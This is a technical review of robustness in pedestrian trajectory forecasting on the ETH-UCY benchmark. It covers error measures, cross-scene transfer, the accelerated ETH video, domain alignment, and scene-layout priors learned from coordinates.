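# Robustness of pedestrian trajectory forecasters to spurious correlations, observation noise and changes of scene

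## The forecasting task, the ETH-UCY benchmark and its error measures

Pedestrian trajectory forecasting predicts where people will walk in the next few seconds, based on where they have just walked. A self-driving car needs such predictions to decide whether to brake for somebody near the kerb, and a delivery robot needs them to choose a route that does not cut across other people's. Older methods used hand-written rules. The best known, the social force model of the 1990s, treats a walker as a particle attracted to a goal and repelled by obstacles and other people. Neural networks trained on recordings of real pedestrians have since replaced these rules almost completely, according to the survey *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (Finet, Da Silva Martins and colleagues, 2025).

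A pedestrian trajectory forecaster takes people's recent positions and predicts their future ones. Researchers usually judge it by how far its predictions are from the recorded paths. A forecaster can do well on this measure by learning regularities in how people walk, which hold on most streets, or by learning patterns specific to the few places that were filmed. Whether a test can distinguish between the two depends on how researchers collected the data, split it and scored the results.

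### From observed positions to predicted ones

Before a forecaster runs, other software usually detects the people in the camera or laser data and follows each of them from frame to frame, so that every person becomes a series of points on a flat map, with coordinates in metres. *Social LSTM* (Alahi, Goel and colleagues, 2016), an early neural forecaster, used the format that is still standard for pedestrians. The points are 0.4 seconds apart. The model receives the last 8 points, covering 3.2 seconds, and predicts the next 12, covering 4.8 seconds. Pedestrians in most recordings average between 1.0 and 1.5 metres per second, according to *OpenTraj* (Amirian, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a comparison of pedestrian datasets. At those speeds, the prediction covers roughly five to seven metres of walking, about the width of a two-lane street.

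Datasets recorded from cars use other observation and prediction windows. *Snapshot* (Uhlemann, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) lists 1 second of observation and 8 of prediction for the Waymo Open Motion dataset, and 5 seconds of observation and 6 of prediction for Argoverse 2. An error in metres is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how far ahead the model was predicting.

Most forecasters have three parts. One of them, the history encoder, compresses a person's eight observed positions into a short list of numbers that summarises their motion. In *Social LSTM* the encoder is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which takes the positions one at a time and updates its summary after each.

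The interaction encoder then combines that summary with those of the people nearby. The number of neighbours changes from moment to moment, but the network needs an input of fixed size. Alahi and colleagues laid a grid around the target person and added up the summaries of everyone in the same cell. *Social GAN* (Gupta, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) dropped the grid, which had left out anyone beyond its edge. Its model adds each person's position relative to the target to their summary, passes each result through a small network, and keeps only the largest value across people in each slot of the output. The result has the same length however many neighbours there are. Many newer models represent people as nodes in a graph and learn a weight for each neighbour.

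The decoder uses this information to predict future positions. Some decoders predict one step at a time and feed each predicted position back in as input, so early errors can accumulate. Others predict all twelve positions at once.

Many forecasters also predict several possible futures from the same past. A person walking straight at a pillar, for example, will pass it on the left or the right. If both are equally common in the training data, the single path that minimises the average squared distance runs into the pillar. Gupta and colleagues addressed this by giving the decoder a vector of random numbers, so that each draw can yield a different path. With this change alone, the model still produced nearly the same path for every draw. So they trained it with a "variety loss", which generates $k$ paths for each example and penalises only the one closest to the truth. This rewards the model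 for spreading its predictions over the plausible paths.

Uhlemann and colleagues argue that in the short term a car's planner mostly needs the single most likely path, since the pedestrian either steps into the road or does not. Their own model predicts only one path.

### The ETH-UCY recordings

The standard benchmark for these models combines two older collections, both made for purposes other than testing forecasters. The ETH half, named after the university in Zurich, comes from *You'll never walk alone* by Pellegrini, Ess and colleagues (2009). They filmed busy places from above to build a motion model for tracking people from a camera on a vehicle. The UCY half, named after the University of Cyprus, comes from *Crowds by Example* by Lerner, Chrysanthou and Lischinski (2007), who wanted more natural crowds in computer animation. For each simulated character, their method searched a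 library of real paths for a similar situation and copied what the real person had done.

Researchers divide ETH-UCY into five scenes, called ETH, HOTEL, UNIV, ZARA1 and ZARA2. Amirian and colleagues give the following figures, with the Zara recordings counted together. The last column gives the number of 4.8-second pieces of track, including pieces they class as static, which make up about a third of the HOTEL total and a quarter of the ZARA total.

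| Recording | Place | People | Minutes of video | Pieces of track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | University entrance | 360 | 13 | 823 |
| HOTEL | Urban street | 390 | 12 | 484 |
| ZARA | Urban street | 489 | 18 | 2,130 |
| UNIV | University campus | 967 | 11.5 | 4,702 |

That is less than an hour of video. Other papers give different pedestrian counts. Gupta and colleagues report 1,536 for the whole benchmark, and Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019), in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, report 1,950. The counts probably differ because the UCY collection contains more sequences than the benchmark has names for, and authors group them differently. By any count the data contain about two thousand people at most, but the number of training examples makes the dataset look larger. Schöller and colleagues cut each track with a sliding window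 of 20 positions, moved one position at a time, so a person who stays in view for 30 positions supplies 11 full-length examples, each nearly identical to the next.

The positions come from human annotators. *Tractable Approximation of Labeled Multi-Object Posterior Densities* (2025) reports that annotators marked people in the ETH half at 2.5 frames per second, and that the dataset's creators converted pixels to metres with a homography, a matrix that maps points in the camera image to points on the ground. According to the notes distributed with those recordings, *ETH Walking Pedestrians Dataset (EWAP)*, the annotators tried to leave out people at the border of the picture, who might have been reacting to somebody outside it. According to OpenTraj's *UCY (Crowds-by-Example) Dataset*, the UCY files store each path as a spline, a curve through a series of marked points. Software fills in the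 positions between those points.

A car's own tracker produces messier tracks than those in ETH-UCY. Uhlemann and colleagues point out that data recorded from vehicles contain occluded people, lost tracks and inaccurate detections. A low error on ETH-UCY is therefore weak evidence of how well a forecaster would work with a poor sensor, unless the experimenters deliberately corrupt the input.

### Training on four scenes, testing on the fifth

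Alahi and colleagues trained and validated their model on four of the five scenes, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this with each scene as the test. This leave-one-out test became the norm. It suits the study of robustness because the model is tested on a scene that was absent from its training data.

Holding out one dataset for testing is a less severe test than it sounds, because ZARA1 and ZARA2 show the same street. Gupta and colleagues therefore describe the benchmark as five sets of data from four scenes. A forecaster tested on ZARA1 has usually trained on ZARA2, so what it learned about that street still holds. The scene is new only when the test set is ETH, HOTEL or UNIV.

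The training itself normally follows empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which means pooling all the training examples and minimising the average error over the pool:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_n),\, y_n\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the forecaster with adjustable parameters $\theta$, $x_n$ is an observed past, $y_n$ is the future that followed it, and $\ell$ measures the error. The formula does not include which scene an example came from, so scenes with more examples count for more. With HOTEL held out, the UNIV recordings supply about 61 percent of the remaining pieces of track in the table above, so the model learns largely what works on a crowded campus. Training will use any regularity that lowers the average error, whether it holds in all four training scenes or only in a single big one.

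### ADE, FDE and a worked example

The simplest forecaster needs no training. The constant velocity model assumes that a person keeps the speed and direction of the last observed step. If $p^t$ is the person's latest position and $p^{t-1}$ the one before it, the predicted position $k$ steps ahead is

$$\hat{p}^{\,t+k} = p^t + k\,(p^t - p^{t-1}), \qquad k = 1, \dots, 12.$$

Schöller and colleagues made this model well known by showing that it can compete with far more elaborate ones.

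Two numbers summarise how wrong a prediction is. The average displacement error (ADE) is the distance between predicted and true position, averaged over all predicted steps. The final displacement error (FDE) is that distance at the last step alone:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{k=1}^{12} \big\|\hat{p}^{\,t+k} - p^{t+k}\big\|, \qquad \text{FDE} = \big\|\hat{p}^{\,t+12} - p^{t+12}\big\|.$$

Papers then average both over all the people in the test scene.

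In an invented example with three future steps, a woman walks along a pavement, and her last two observed positions are (−0.5, 0) and (0, 0), in metres. The constant velocity model predicts (0.5, 0), (1.0, 0) and (1.5, 0). She instead slows down and turns towards a shop door, and her actual positions are (0.5, 0), (1.0, 0.1) and (1.2, 0.4). The distances between the predicted and actual positions are 0, 0.1 and √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 metres. The ADE is the mean of these distances, 0.6 / 3 = 0.2 metres, and the FDE is the last one, 0.5 metres.

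Models that return several futures are usually scored by best-of-20. *Social-STGCNN* (2020) predicts a bell-shaped probability distribution for each future position, draws 20 samples from it, and computes the errors from the sample closest to the truth. If a forecaster offers a second path for the woman on the pavement, through (0.5, 0), (1.0, 0.1) and (1.3, 0.4), that path's ADE of about 0.03 metres and FDE of 0.1 metres become the reported errors. The score would be the same if the forecaster had also offered a path that led her into traffic. Best-of-20 rewards a model for including an accurate path among its samples, which it can partly achieve by spreading its guesses widely.

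Error figures from different papers may not be comparable even when the measure has the same name. Alahi and colleagues reported an average FDE of 0.61 for their *Social LSTM* over the five scenes. Two years later, Gupta and colleagues reported an average FDE of 1.54 metres for the same method over the same twelve steps, although both papers define FDE identically. Their definitions of ADE differ, since Alahi and colleagues call it a mean square error, whereas later work uses plain distance. Comparisons within one table, where one team ran or at least checked every result, are much safer.

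### How researchers use the benchmark now

ETH-UCY remains the common benchmark for pedestrian trajectory forecasting. Finet and colleagues searched the literature from 2020 to 2024 for models that predict several interacting pedestrians and had results on ETH-UCY, and found 155 papers that met their criteria. They call it the de facto benchmark, but also describe it as small by modern standards, with limited coverage of complex interactions. They also note that many leading models now differ by only a few centimetres, which makes the ranking doubtful when sensor error is considered. The recordings are also still used for their original purpose, tracking. *Tractable Approximation of Labeled Multi-Object Posterior Densities* tests a tracking method on six people from the ETH half.

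Other datasets include more people than ETH-UCY. The Stanford Drone Dataset, filmed over a university campus, contains the trajectories of about 19,000 moving people and vehicles. Argoverse 2 has more than 250,000 driving scenes of 11 seconds each, from which Uhlemann and colleagues extracted over a million pedestrian samples. It also includes real traffic and realistic tracking errors. The advantages of ETH-UCY are that nearly every method has a score on it and that it has few enough scenes for a researcher to examine each one when a model fails.

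### Three faults that a single error figure can hide

A forecaster that scored well on a benchmark may still fail on the street, and the causes differ.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. For example, a forecaster trained on students crossing a campus might be used outside a railway station during the morning rush hour, where people walk faster and closer together. Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues (2024) observe in *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* that training and test data rarely come from the same distribution in practice.

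A spurious correlation is a link between an input and the future path that holds in the training data but need not hold elsewhere. For example, if nearly everyone who walks along the right-hand kerb of the training street turns in at a bus stop, a forecaster can lower its training error by associating that kerb with turning. On a street without a bus stop, it will then predict turns for people who walk straight along the kerb.

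Observation noise is error in the observed positions. For example, if a parked van hides a man for half a second, the tracker may afterwards place him 30 centimetres from his true position or assign him the identity of the woman who just passed him.

A model can be sensitive to observation noise without relying on spurious correlations, although some authors group the two problems together, as Hagenus and colleagues do when they count sensor noise among the "spurious features" that a robust model should ignore. The clearest example is the constant velocity model. It has no training data, so it cannot have learned patterns specific to any scene. But it has no defence against jitter, as Schöller and colleagues acknowledge, because it does no filtering. If the latest observed position is wrong by $e$ and the one before it is right, the starting point and every predicted step are each off by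 $e$, so the prediction $k$ steps ahead is off by $(k+1)\,e$. An error of 5 centimetres in the latest position therefore grows to 65 centimetres at the twelfth step.

A neural forecaster trained with random jitter added to its positions can learn to smooth over all eight observed points, so an error of 5 centimetres will hardly disturb it. But the jitter leaves the link between the kerb and the turn at the bus stop intact. The model will therefore still predict turns on streets where nobody turns, and a test that only adds noise to the input will miss this failure. Schöller and colleagues found that neural networks learn such correlations from the ETH-UCY recordings, where the positions are hand-annotated and sensor jitter is not a plausible explanation. One of their countermeasures was to rotate the training paths at random, which weakens any preference for a direction but does not help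 with sensor noise.

The faults can also interact. A false cue does no visible harm until a distribution shift breaks the correlation behind it, and it even improves the score on a test street that also has a bus stop. Noise can become a false cue if the noisiest recordings happen to come from the place where people walk fastest.

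## How recording places differ and what a change of place costs

A change of recording place can at once alter how fast people walk, how abruptly they change speed, how crowded the space is, which way people head and how obstacles are laid out. Tracks alone are enough to measure the first four. Layout is harder to quantify, because a wall or a bench appears in the tracks only as a spot where nobody walks.

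Xu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Trajectory Prediction via Transferable GNN*, calculated some of these quantities for each ETH-UCY scene. They count in sequences, each containing everyone present during one window of time. The windows overlap, which is presumably why UNIV has 24,334 tracks from about a thousand people. The last two rows below show each scene's average divided by the lowest scene's average.

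| | ETH | HOTEL | UNIV | ZARA1 | ZARA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 70 | 301 | 947 | 602 | 921 |
| Tracks in those sequences | 181 | 1,053 | 24,334 | 2,253 | 5,833 |
| People per sequence | 2.6 | 3.5 | 25.7 | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| Relative speed | 2.5 | 1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Relative acceleration | 5.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1 |

The ratios are safer to use than the printed speeds, which lie between 0.18 and 0.44 metres per second, far below the 1.0 to 1.5 that Amirian and colleagues measured in most pedestrian datasets. The unit may be wrong, or standing people may have lowered the printed averages but not those of Amirian and colleagues, who left out every piece of track shorter than a metre. If standing people are the cause, the ratios are somewhat distorted too, because a large share of the people in HOTEL are standing.

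Crowding varies most, with ten times as many people per sequence in UNIV as in ETH. Statistics can also differ between recordings of the same place. ZARA1 and ZARA2 show the same street, yet people in ZARA1 move 1.8 times as fast on average as people in ZARA2, and ZARA2 is 1.7 times as crowded.

These differences still cover only part of what pedestrians do. Amirian and colleagues compared ETH-UCY with about a dozen other recordings on a wider set of indicators, including path efficiency, which is the straight-line distance between the ends of a track divided by the distance walked. Path efficiency exceeds 90 percent almost everywhere, and the ETH and UCY paths tend to be straighter than the rest. The ETH and ZARA recordings also show little variation in speed within a track. To measure collision avoidance, the researchers calculated how soon two people would collide if both kept their current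 velocity. They found little such interaction in most samples in most datasets.

ETH-UCY differs most from laboratory recordings of crowds in a narrow corridor, where people move slowly and take less direct paths. In the Stanford Drone Dataset, recorded on a campus, many people stroll and wander off a straight line. A forecaster that passes every leave-one-out test on ETH-UCY has been tested on changes of pace and crowding, but on hardly any winding paths or packed crowds. Amirian and colleagues suggest that this may be why models that ignore neighbours do rather well on ETH-UCY.

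### Training on one scene and testing on another

The leave-one-out test trains on four scenes at once, so it can't isolate the effect of moving from one particular scene to another. Xu and colleagues therefore trained forecasters on each of the five scenes in turn and tested them on each of the other four, which gives 20 tasks. The table shows the best-of-20 ADE in metres for *Social-STGCNN*, one of the five existing forecasters they ran.

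| Trained on | Tested on ETH | HOTEL | UNIV | ZARA1 | ZARA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | – | 1.83 | 1.58 | 1.30 | 1.31 |
| HOTEL | 3.02 | – | 1.38 | 2.63 | 1.58 |
| UNIV | 1.16 | 0.70 | – | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| ZARA1 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 0.73 | – | 0.47 |
| ZARA2 | 0.98 | 1.09 | 0.74 | 0.50 | – |

The worst move, from HOTEL to ETH, produces more than six times the error of the best, from ZARA1 to ZARA2. The choice of architecture matters much less. Across all five existing forecasters, the error lies between 3.02 and 3.32 for the worst move and between 0.47 and 0.52 for the best.

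Direction of travel matters as well. HOTEL to ZARA1 gives 2.63, but ZARA1 to HOTEL gives 1.05.

Speed explains a good part of this pattern. With HOTEL as the training scene, the four errors rise in the order of the targets' average speeds, and the errors on the two fast scenes, ETH and ZARA1, are much larger than the other two. Scale may contribute, since people who walk further in 4.8 seconds leave more room for error in metres, but it doesn't seem to be the full explanation. The forecaster trained on UNIV has an error of only 1.16 on the same fast walkers in ETH. The ETH row is also hard to explain by scale, because every target there is slower than the training scene and the slowest, HOTEL, has the largest error. A forecaster seems to learn the walking speed of its training scene and apply it to people who walk at a different speed.

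Speed cannot fully explain the effect of changing scenes, because ZARA1 and ZARA2 differ in speed by a factor of 1.8, yet moving a forecaster between them increases error less than for any other pair. Xu and colleagues attribute this to similar surroundings. Another peculiarity of HOTEL, which Monti, Porrello and colleagues also mention in *How many Observations are Enough?*, is that its paths run mostly at right angles to those in the other four scenes.

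### How much of the loss is shift, and how much is scarce data

Every forecaster in that table was trained with some data from the place where it was tested. Xu and colleagues trained the existing forecasters on the source scene and on the target scene's validation set, which is separate from the test data. They did this to make the comparison fair, because their own method, T-GNN, needs some tracks from the target. On five of the 20 tasks, they repeated the training without any target data.

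| Task | *Social-STGCNN*, no target data | *Social-STGCNN*, with target validation set | T-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH to HOTEL | 2.18 | 1.83 | 1.13 |
| HOTEL to UNIV | 2.30 | 1.38 | 1.08 |
| UNIV to ZARA1 | 1.59 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| ZARA1 to ZARA2 | 1.23 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| ZARA2 to ETH | 1.73 | 0.98 | 0.87 |

The first column of results applies to a robot on its first day in a new street. That column's average is 1.81 metres, against 1.10 metres in the second.

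The ZARA1 to ZARA2 error is the strangest, because 1.23 metres is very high for a second recording of the same street, especially with 20 guesses allowed. *Spatio-Temporal Graph Transformer Networks for Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2020) lists an ADE of 0.77 on ZARA2 for a linear regression that makes a single guess, so the network trained on ZARA1 alone did worse than a straight line. Perhaps 602 heavily overlapping sequences are too few to teach a network that people mostly keep the same speed and direction. Or the network may have tied its predictions to the faster pace of ZARA1, which cannot happen with a line fitted to each person's own track.

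The amount of training data gives some support to the first explanation. *Social-STGCNN* has an average error over the four targets of 1.51 when trained on ETH and 2.15 when trained on HOTEL, the two smallest scenes, but between 0.81 and 0.83 when trained on any of the three larger ones. The amount of data does not explain how the scenes rank within those groups, however. HOTEL has four times as many sequences as ETH but is the worse training scene, and UNIV has nearly eleven times as many tracks as ZARA1 but is no better.

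Another experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests that differences between scenes increase forecasting errors. They trained three forecasters on the validation portion of ETH and tested them on its non-overlapping test portion. The errors were much lower than in the leave-one-out test. ETH is the smallest scene, so the forecasters did better with a little local data than with much more data from other scenes. However, a model can also learn the layout of a place and the habits of people there from local data, so the result does not show that the forecasters became better at predicting pedestrians in general.

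To separate the two causes, researchers would have to train a forecaster on the same number of sequences from each scene, then test each one on unseen tracks from its own scene and on the other four scenes. The difference between those two errors would be the error added by the change of scene. Xu and colleagues did not run this comparison, so their figures show that both causes contribute, but not how much each one does.

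### Aligning the features of two scenes

T-GNN tries to reduce the loss by making the network's internal description of the two scenes similar. A graph network first turns each person's observed track, along with the distances to neighbours, into a feature vector $f_i$. It holds 64 numbers for each of the eight observed steps. The numbers of people differ between scenes, so the method condenses everyone into a single vector $c$, a weighted average:

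$$\beta_i = \frac{\exp\!\big(h^\top \tanh(W f_i)\big)}{\sum_j \exp\!\big(h^\top \tanh(W f_j)\big)}, \qquad c = \sum_i \beta_i f_i .$$

The network learns $h$ and $W$, and through them how much weight each person gets. It does this once for people from the source scene, giving $c_s$, and once for people from the target scene, giving $c_t$. Training then minimises

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{D_f}\,\lVert c_s - c_t \rVert^2 ,$$

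where $L_{\text{pred}}$ is the prediction loss on the source scene, $D_f$ is 64, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the alignment. Only source tracks enter the prediction loss. From the target's validation set T-GNN receives the observed 3.2 seconds of each track and never the future that followed, whereas the existing forecasters received both.

Over the 20 tasks, the average ADE falls from 1.22, the best figure among the existing forecasters, to 0.96, and the average FDE from 2.29 to 1.82. The gain comes from the target data and how it is used, not from a better network. When Xu and colleagues trained the same network without any target data, its average ADE over the five tasks above was 1.81, as bad as *Social-STGCNN*. Pooling source and target tracks, including their futures, lowered it to 1.13, and alignment lowered it to 0.80. Replacing the learned weights with a plain average gave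 1.03, so the weighting accounts for much of the benefit.

The method does better with less information about the target, which is surprising because the futures are what a forecaster has to learn. Xu and colleagues take the result as evidence that pooling data from different places is a poor way to use it. They don't report the spread over repeated training runs, which makes it harder to judge how firm the result is. They also compared five values of $\lambda$ on the same 20 tasks, and the reported 0.96 is for the best one, $\lambda = 1$. Someone setting up a robot in a new place would have no test results for choosing $\lambda$. The average was 1.05 at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 1.31 at $\lambda = 10$, compared with 1.22 for the best existing forecaster.

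Too much alignment probably does harm because some differences between places are real. A packed campus and a nearly empty entrance should produce different features, and a penalty that forces their averages together can remove information about crowding that the predictor needs. The gains are also smallest where improvement is most needed. With HOTEL as the training scene, the average error falls by 15 percent, from 2.15 to 1.82, compared with 22 to 28 percent for the other four training scenes.

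T-GNN thus helps only in places where someone has already recorded people walking.

### The accelerated ETH video

In the statistics, ETH has the fastest walkers and the most abrupt changes of speed of any scene, but some of that may come from the video file. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2019), in *SR-LSTM*, point out that the original ETH footage is an accelerated version, in which 6 frames correspond to 0.4 seconds. Gupta and colleagues had treated 10 frames as 0.4 seconds, which is right for a video at 25 frames per second. *Trajectory Prediction by Coupling Scene-LSTM with Human Movement LSTM* (2019) gives this rate for all five recordings, while *TrajGATFormer* (2025) gives it only for HOTEL.

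If 6 frames cover 0.4 seconds, 10 frames cover 0.67 seconds. A woman walking at 1.3 metres per second moves 0.87 metres in that time, but the data record her as covering that distance in 0.4 seconds, or 2.2 metres per second, a jogging speed. All recorded speeds rise by a factor of 10/6, about 1.7, and all accelerations by the square of that, about 2.8.

The faulty sampling also lengthens the task. A forecaster tested on uncorrected ETH has to predict twelve steps of 0.67 seconds, or 8 seconds of walking, compared with 4.8 seconds in the other scenes. A person must also stay in view for about 13 seconds instead of 8 to provide a complete example, which leaves fewer examples.

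Xu and colleagues describe no correction. If they used the uncorrected tracks, correcting them would lower ETH's speed from 2.5 to 1.5 times HOTEL's, below ZARA1's, and its acceleration from 5.0 to 1.8 times ZARA2's, below HOTEL's. ETH would then be an ordinary scene in both speed and acceleration, and the tasks that transfer to or from it would overstate how much a real change of place worsens forecasts.

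Zhang and colleagues measured how correcting the frame rate affected prediction, using a plain LSTM that treats each person separately and the leave-one-out test. The ADE on ETH fell from 1.00 to 0.84 metres, and the average over the five scenes fell from 0.63 to 0.55. For the other four scenes, only the ETH tracks in the training set changed, yet the error on ZARA1 fell from 0.58 to 0.43. It seems the network had learned from the falsely fast ETH tracks to expect a walking pace that does not occur at ZARA1. The ZARA1 figure may be unreliable, though. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers next added random rotation of the training data, so it may vary a good deal from one training run to another.

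The correction removes only part of ETH's difficulty. If errors had shrunk in proportion to distance walked, the ADE of 1.00 would have fallen to 0.60. Even with corrected data, the best model of Zhang and colleagues has a higher error on ETH (0.63) than on any of the other four scenes, the next highest being UNIV (0.51).

Later studies differ in which version of the ETH scene they use. Yu and colleagues follow the preprocessing of Zhang and colleagues, and Monti and colleagues say they adopt the 6-frame correction to compare fairly with both. Others kept the older files, and results from the two versions appear in the same tables. Yu and colleagues compare their ADE of 0.36 on ETH with 0.81 for *Social GAN*, a figure from the original paper, which used 10-frame sampling. The difference of 0.45 metres therefore reflects both a better forecaster and an easier test. Zhang and colleagues also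 mixed the two versions when they compared their results with earlier work. An ETH score is hard to interpret as a measure of robustness without knowing which version of the scene produced it.

### Predicting the cost of a move

Speed and crowding are crude descriptions of a place, and researchers in two recent studies looked for better ones. In *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how well a forecaster will transfer from one dataset to another. They used 24 datasets, mostly recordings of road traffic, and counted each of the five ETH-UCY scenes as a separate dataset.

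They first trained a single network on all 24. It compresses the observed motion of each person or vehicle into 32 numbers, from which it must both reconstruct the past and predict the future. The researchers then described each dataset by the mean and covariance of these numbers, in effect a bell-shaped cloud in 32 dimensions, and compared clouds by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \int p(z)\,\log\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}\,dz .$$

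Here $P$ is the cloud of the test dataset, with density $p$, and $Q$ is that of the training dataset, with density $q$. The value is large when the test data often contain motion that is rare in the training data. It may not be large if the two datasets are swapped. This asymmetry suits the problem, since moving from HOTEL to ZARA1 reduces accuracy far more than moving from ZARA1 to HOTEL.

To check the measure, Westny and colleagues trained a reduced version of the traffic model QCNet separately on each dataset and tested each trained model on the other 23 datasets. Across the 552 pairs, the rank correlation between divergence and error was 0.81, where 1 means the two orderings agree perfectly. For the ratio of average speeds alone, the correlation with error was 0.62. Choosing training data by divergence gave one of the three best sources for 83 percent of the targets, compared with 38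 percent for choosing the dataset with the closest average speed and 21 percent for choosing the largest dataset.

This is good evidence that places differ in more than average speed. It is weaker evidence about moves between pedestrian scenes, because only 20 of the 552 pairs have an ETH-UCY scene at both ends. A measure that did little more than tell walkers from motorway traffic would score well over the whole set. Errors in metres are also naturally larger where the traffic is faster. Westny and colleagues found that several traffic datasets transferred surprisingly well to the pedestrian ones, and they suspect that scoring by the best of several guesses makes a forecaster look better than it is when everything moves slowly.

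ETH again differs from the other four scenes. In a version of the analysis that left three traffic datasets out of the network's training, the divergence was between 21 and 26 when ETH was the training set for another ETH-UCY scene, and below 1 among the other four. The contents of the five sets are uncertain, however. The paper lists 4,013 to 4,196 samples for each, although the scenes differ greatly in size. Such similar totals would be easier to explain if each set pooled the four training scenes of a leave-one-out test. The set labelled ETH would then be the one without ETH footage, and the high divergence would mean that the other scenes do not cover what ETH contains. On either reading, ETH differs from the other scenes, and if the tracks are uncorrected, the accelerated video is one possible reason.

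*SceneSelect* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) sorts the data by situation, regardless of where it was recorded. It calculates features of speed, crowding and interaction for each piece of track, such as the number of neighbours within a fixed radius and the curvature of the path. A clustering algorithm divides the pieces into five types, including dense crowds, nearly static groups and fast, complicated motion. A small classifier identifies the type of a new piece correctly 84 percent of the time, and a lookup table then sends the piece to the existing forecaster that works best on that type.

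The idea fits the evidence from the two ZARA recordings, which show the same street under different conditions at different times. The measured benefit on ETH-UCY is small, with an ADE of 0.79 against 0.81 for the best single forecaster. The FDE falls much further, from 1.66 to 1.09, which is odd when the average error over all steps barely changes. The paper's text also gives an ADE of 0.36 where its tables give 0.79.

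A more serious problem is how Wang and colleagues filled the lookup table. They describe the evaluation data as held out, but define the error used to choose between forecasters over the test samples of each type. If the final scores come from those same samples, the forecasters were chosen using the test answers, and that alone could produce an advantage of 0.02 metres. A convincing test would fill the table using data from some recording places and then use it unchanged in another.

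## Scene layout memorised from coordinates

Most forecasters tested on ETH-UCY receive only people's coordinates, without an image of the scene. They can still learn something about its layout, because doors, walls and paths shape the tracks. Schöller and colleagues use the term "environmental prior" for a pattern of movement that a network learns from its training scenes and then applies everywhere. In their example, people in the car park of a shopping centre tend to walk either towards the shops or away from them.

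Absolute positions make it easy for a network to learn scene-specific habits, since each area of a scene has its own range of coordinates. Suppose a training scene has a door at (12, 3) and most people who come near it turn left. A network can lower its training error by predicting a left turn for anyone near (12, 3), even though nothing in its input represents a door. In another scene, the same coordinates may be in the middle of a lawn.

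The usual remedy is to feed the network the displacements $\Delta^t = p^t - p^{t-1}$, which do not depend on where in the scene a person walks. Zhang and colleagues instead moved the origin to each person's latest position, which also removes the location from the input, and got lower errors than with displacements.

Both versions preserve the direction of movement. On a street that runs along the x-axis, nearly every displacement is close to (0.5, 0) or (−0.5, 0), so a network can learn that people move along that axis. If someone in a new scene walks along the y-axis, the network may bend the predicted path towards the x-axis.

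### Walking at right angles to the training data

In the coordinates that Schöller and colleagues used, most tracks in the HOTEL scene run vertically, while most in the other four scenes run horizontally. A network trained on those four scenes therefore learns the wrong direction for HOTEL.

To measure the damage, they trained three versions of a small feed-forward network that takes all the observed steps at once and has two hidden layers, of 60 and 30 units. The first version received absolute positions and the second relative motion. For the third, which also received relative motion, they rotated each training path once by a random angle and discarded the original, so this version had no more training data than the others.

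| Model | ADE on HOTEL | FDE on HOTEL | ADE, average of five scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, absolute positions | 1.59 | 3.12 | 0.74 |
| Network, relative motion | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Network, relative motion and rotation | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Constant velocity | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.39 |

The researchers repeated the test with RED, a stronger network that reads the steps in sequence. Its FDE on HOTEL fell from 2.80 to 0.92 and then to 0.56. (The paper prints the same three HOTEL ADE figures for RED as for the feed-forward network, which looks like a copying slip.)

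An LSTM did even worse on HOTEL, with an ADE of 2.91, but a linear regression on the full motion history scored 0.39. The linear model probably did better because it is too rigid to learn that people turn left near one particular point. Schöller and colleagues suspect that environmental priors also explain the poor LSTM scores in an earlier paper, which had attributed them to the LSTM's lack of information about neighbours.

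Excluding HOTEL, the feed-forward network's average ADE is about 0.53 with absolute positions, 0.44 with relative motion and 0.45 with rotation added. Hiding the location thus helped everywhere, but rotation helped only on HOTEL. The other four scenes share a main walking direction, so a bias towards that direction does no harm there, and a forecaster with this bias could still pass the leave-one-out test on all four.

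### How good the constant velocity model is

The constant velocity model cannot have an environmental prior, and it beat every network that made a single prediction. Its average ADE was 0.39, compared with 0.44 for RED and 0.45 for the model of Zhang and colleagues. This is the study's best-known result, but nearly all of the lead over RED comes from HOTEL, where the difference is 0.20 metres. The difference is at most 0.02 metres on ETH and UNIV and zero on ZARA1 and ZARA2, so RED was about as accurate as the constant velocity model on those four scenes.

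Schöller and colleagues also made a version that predicts 20 paths by adding random noise, with a standard deviation of 25 degrees, to the walking direction. Its best-of-20 ADE averaged 0.28, compared with 0.32 for *Social GAN*. *Social GAN* did better on UNIV, ZARA1 and ZARA2, so its higher average error comes from ETH and HOTEL.

*Evaluating Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods with Respect to Autonomous Driving* (Uhlemann, Fent and Lienkamp, 2023) compared newer networks with the same constant-velocity baseline. The baseline's ADE was 0.52, higher than Schöller and colleagues had measured, perhaps because they had accepted tracks with as few as two future steps, which are easier to predict. The best of the newer networks, AgentFormer, reached 0.23, but it had 20 guesses and the baseline had one, so the gap overstates how much the network had learned. Researchers still use the baseline,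 and *Learned versus Kinematic Trajectory Prediction under Reduced Observation Frequency* (2026), a study of vehicles, describes it as strong.

### Does a network need the older steps or the neighbours?

Because a model that uses only one person's last two positions did well, Schöller and colleagues asked whether networks gain anything from the rest of their input. They kept using relative motion and rotation in these experiments so that directional habits would not distort the results.

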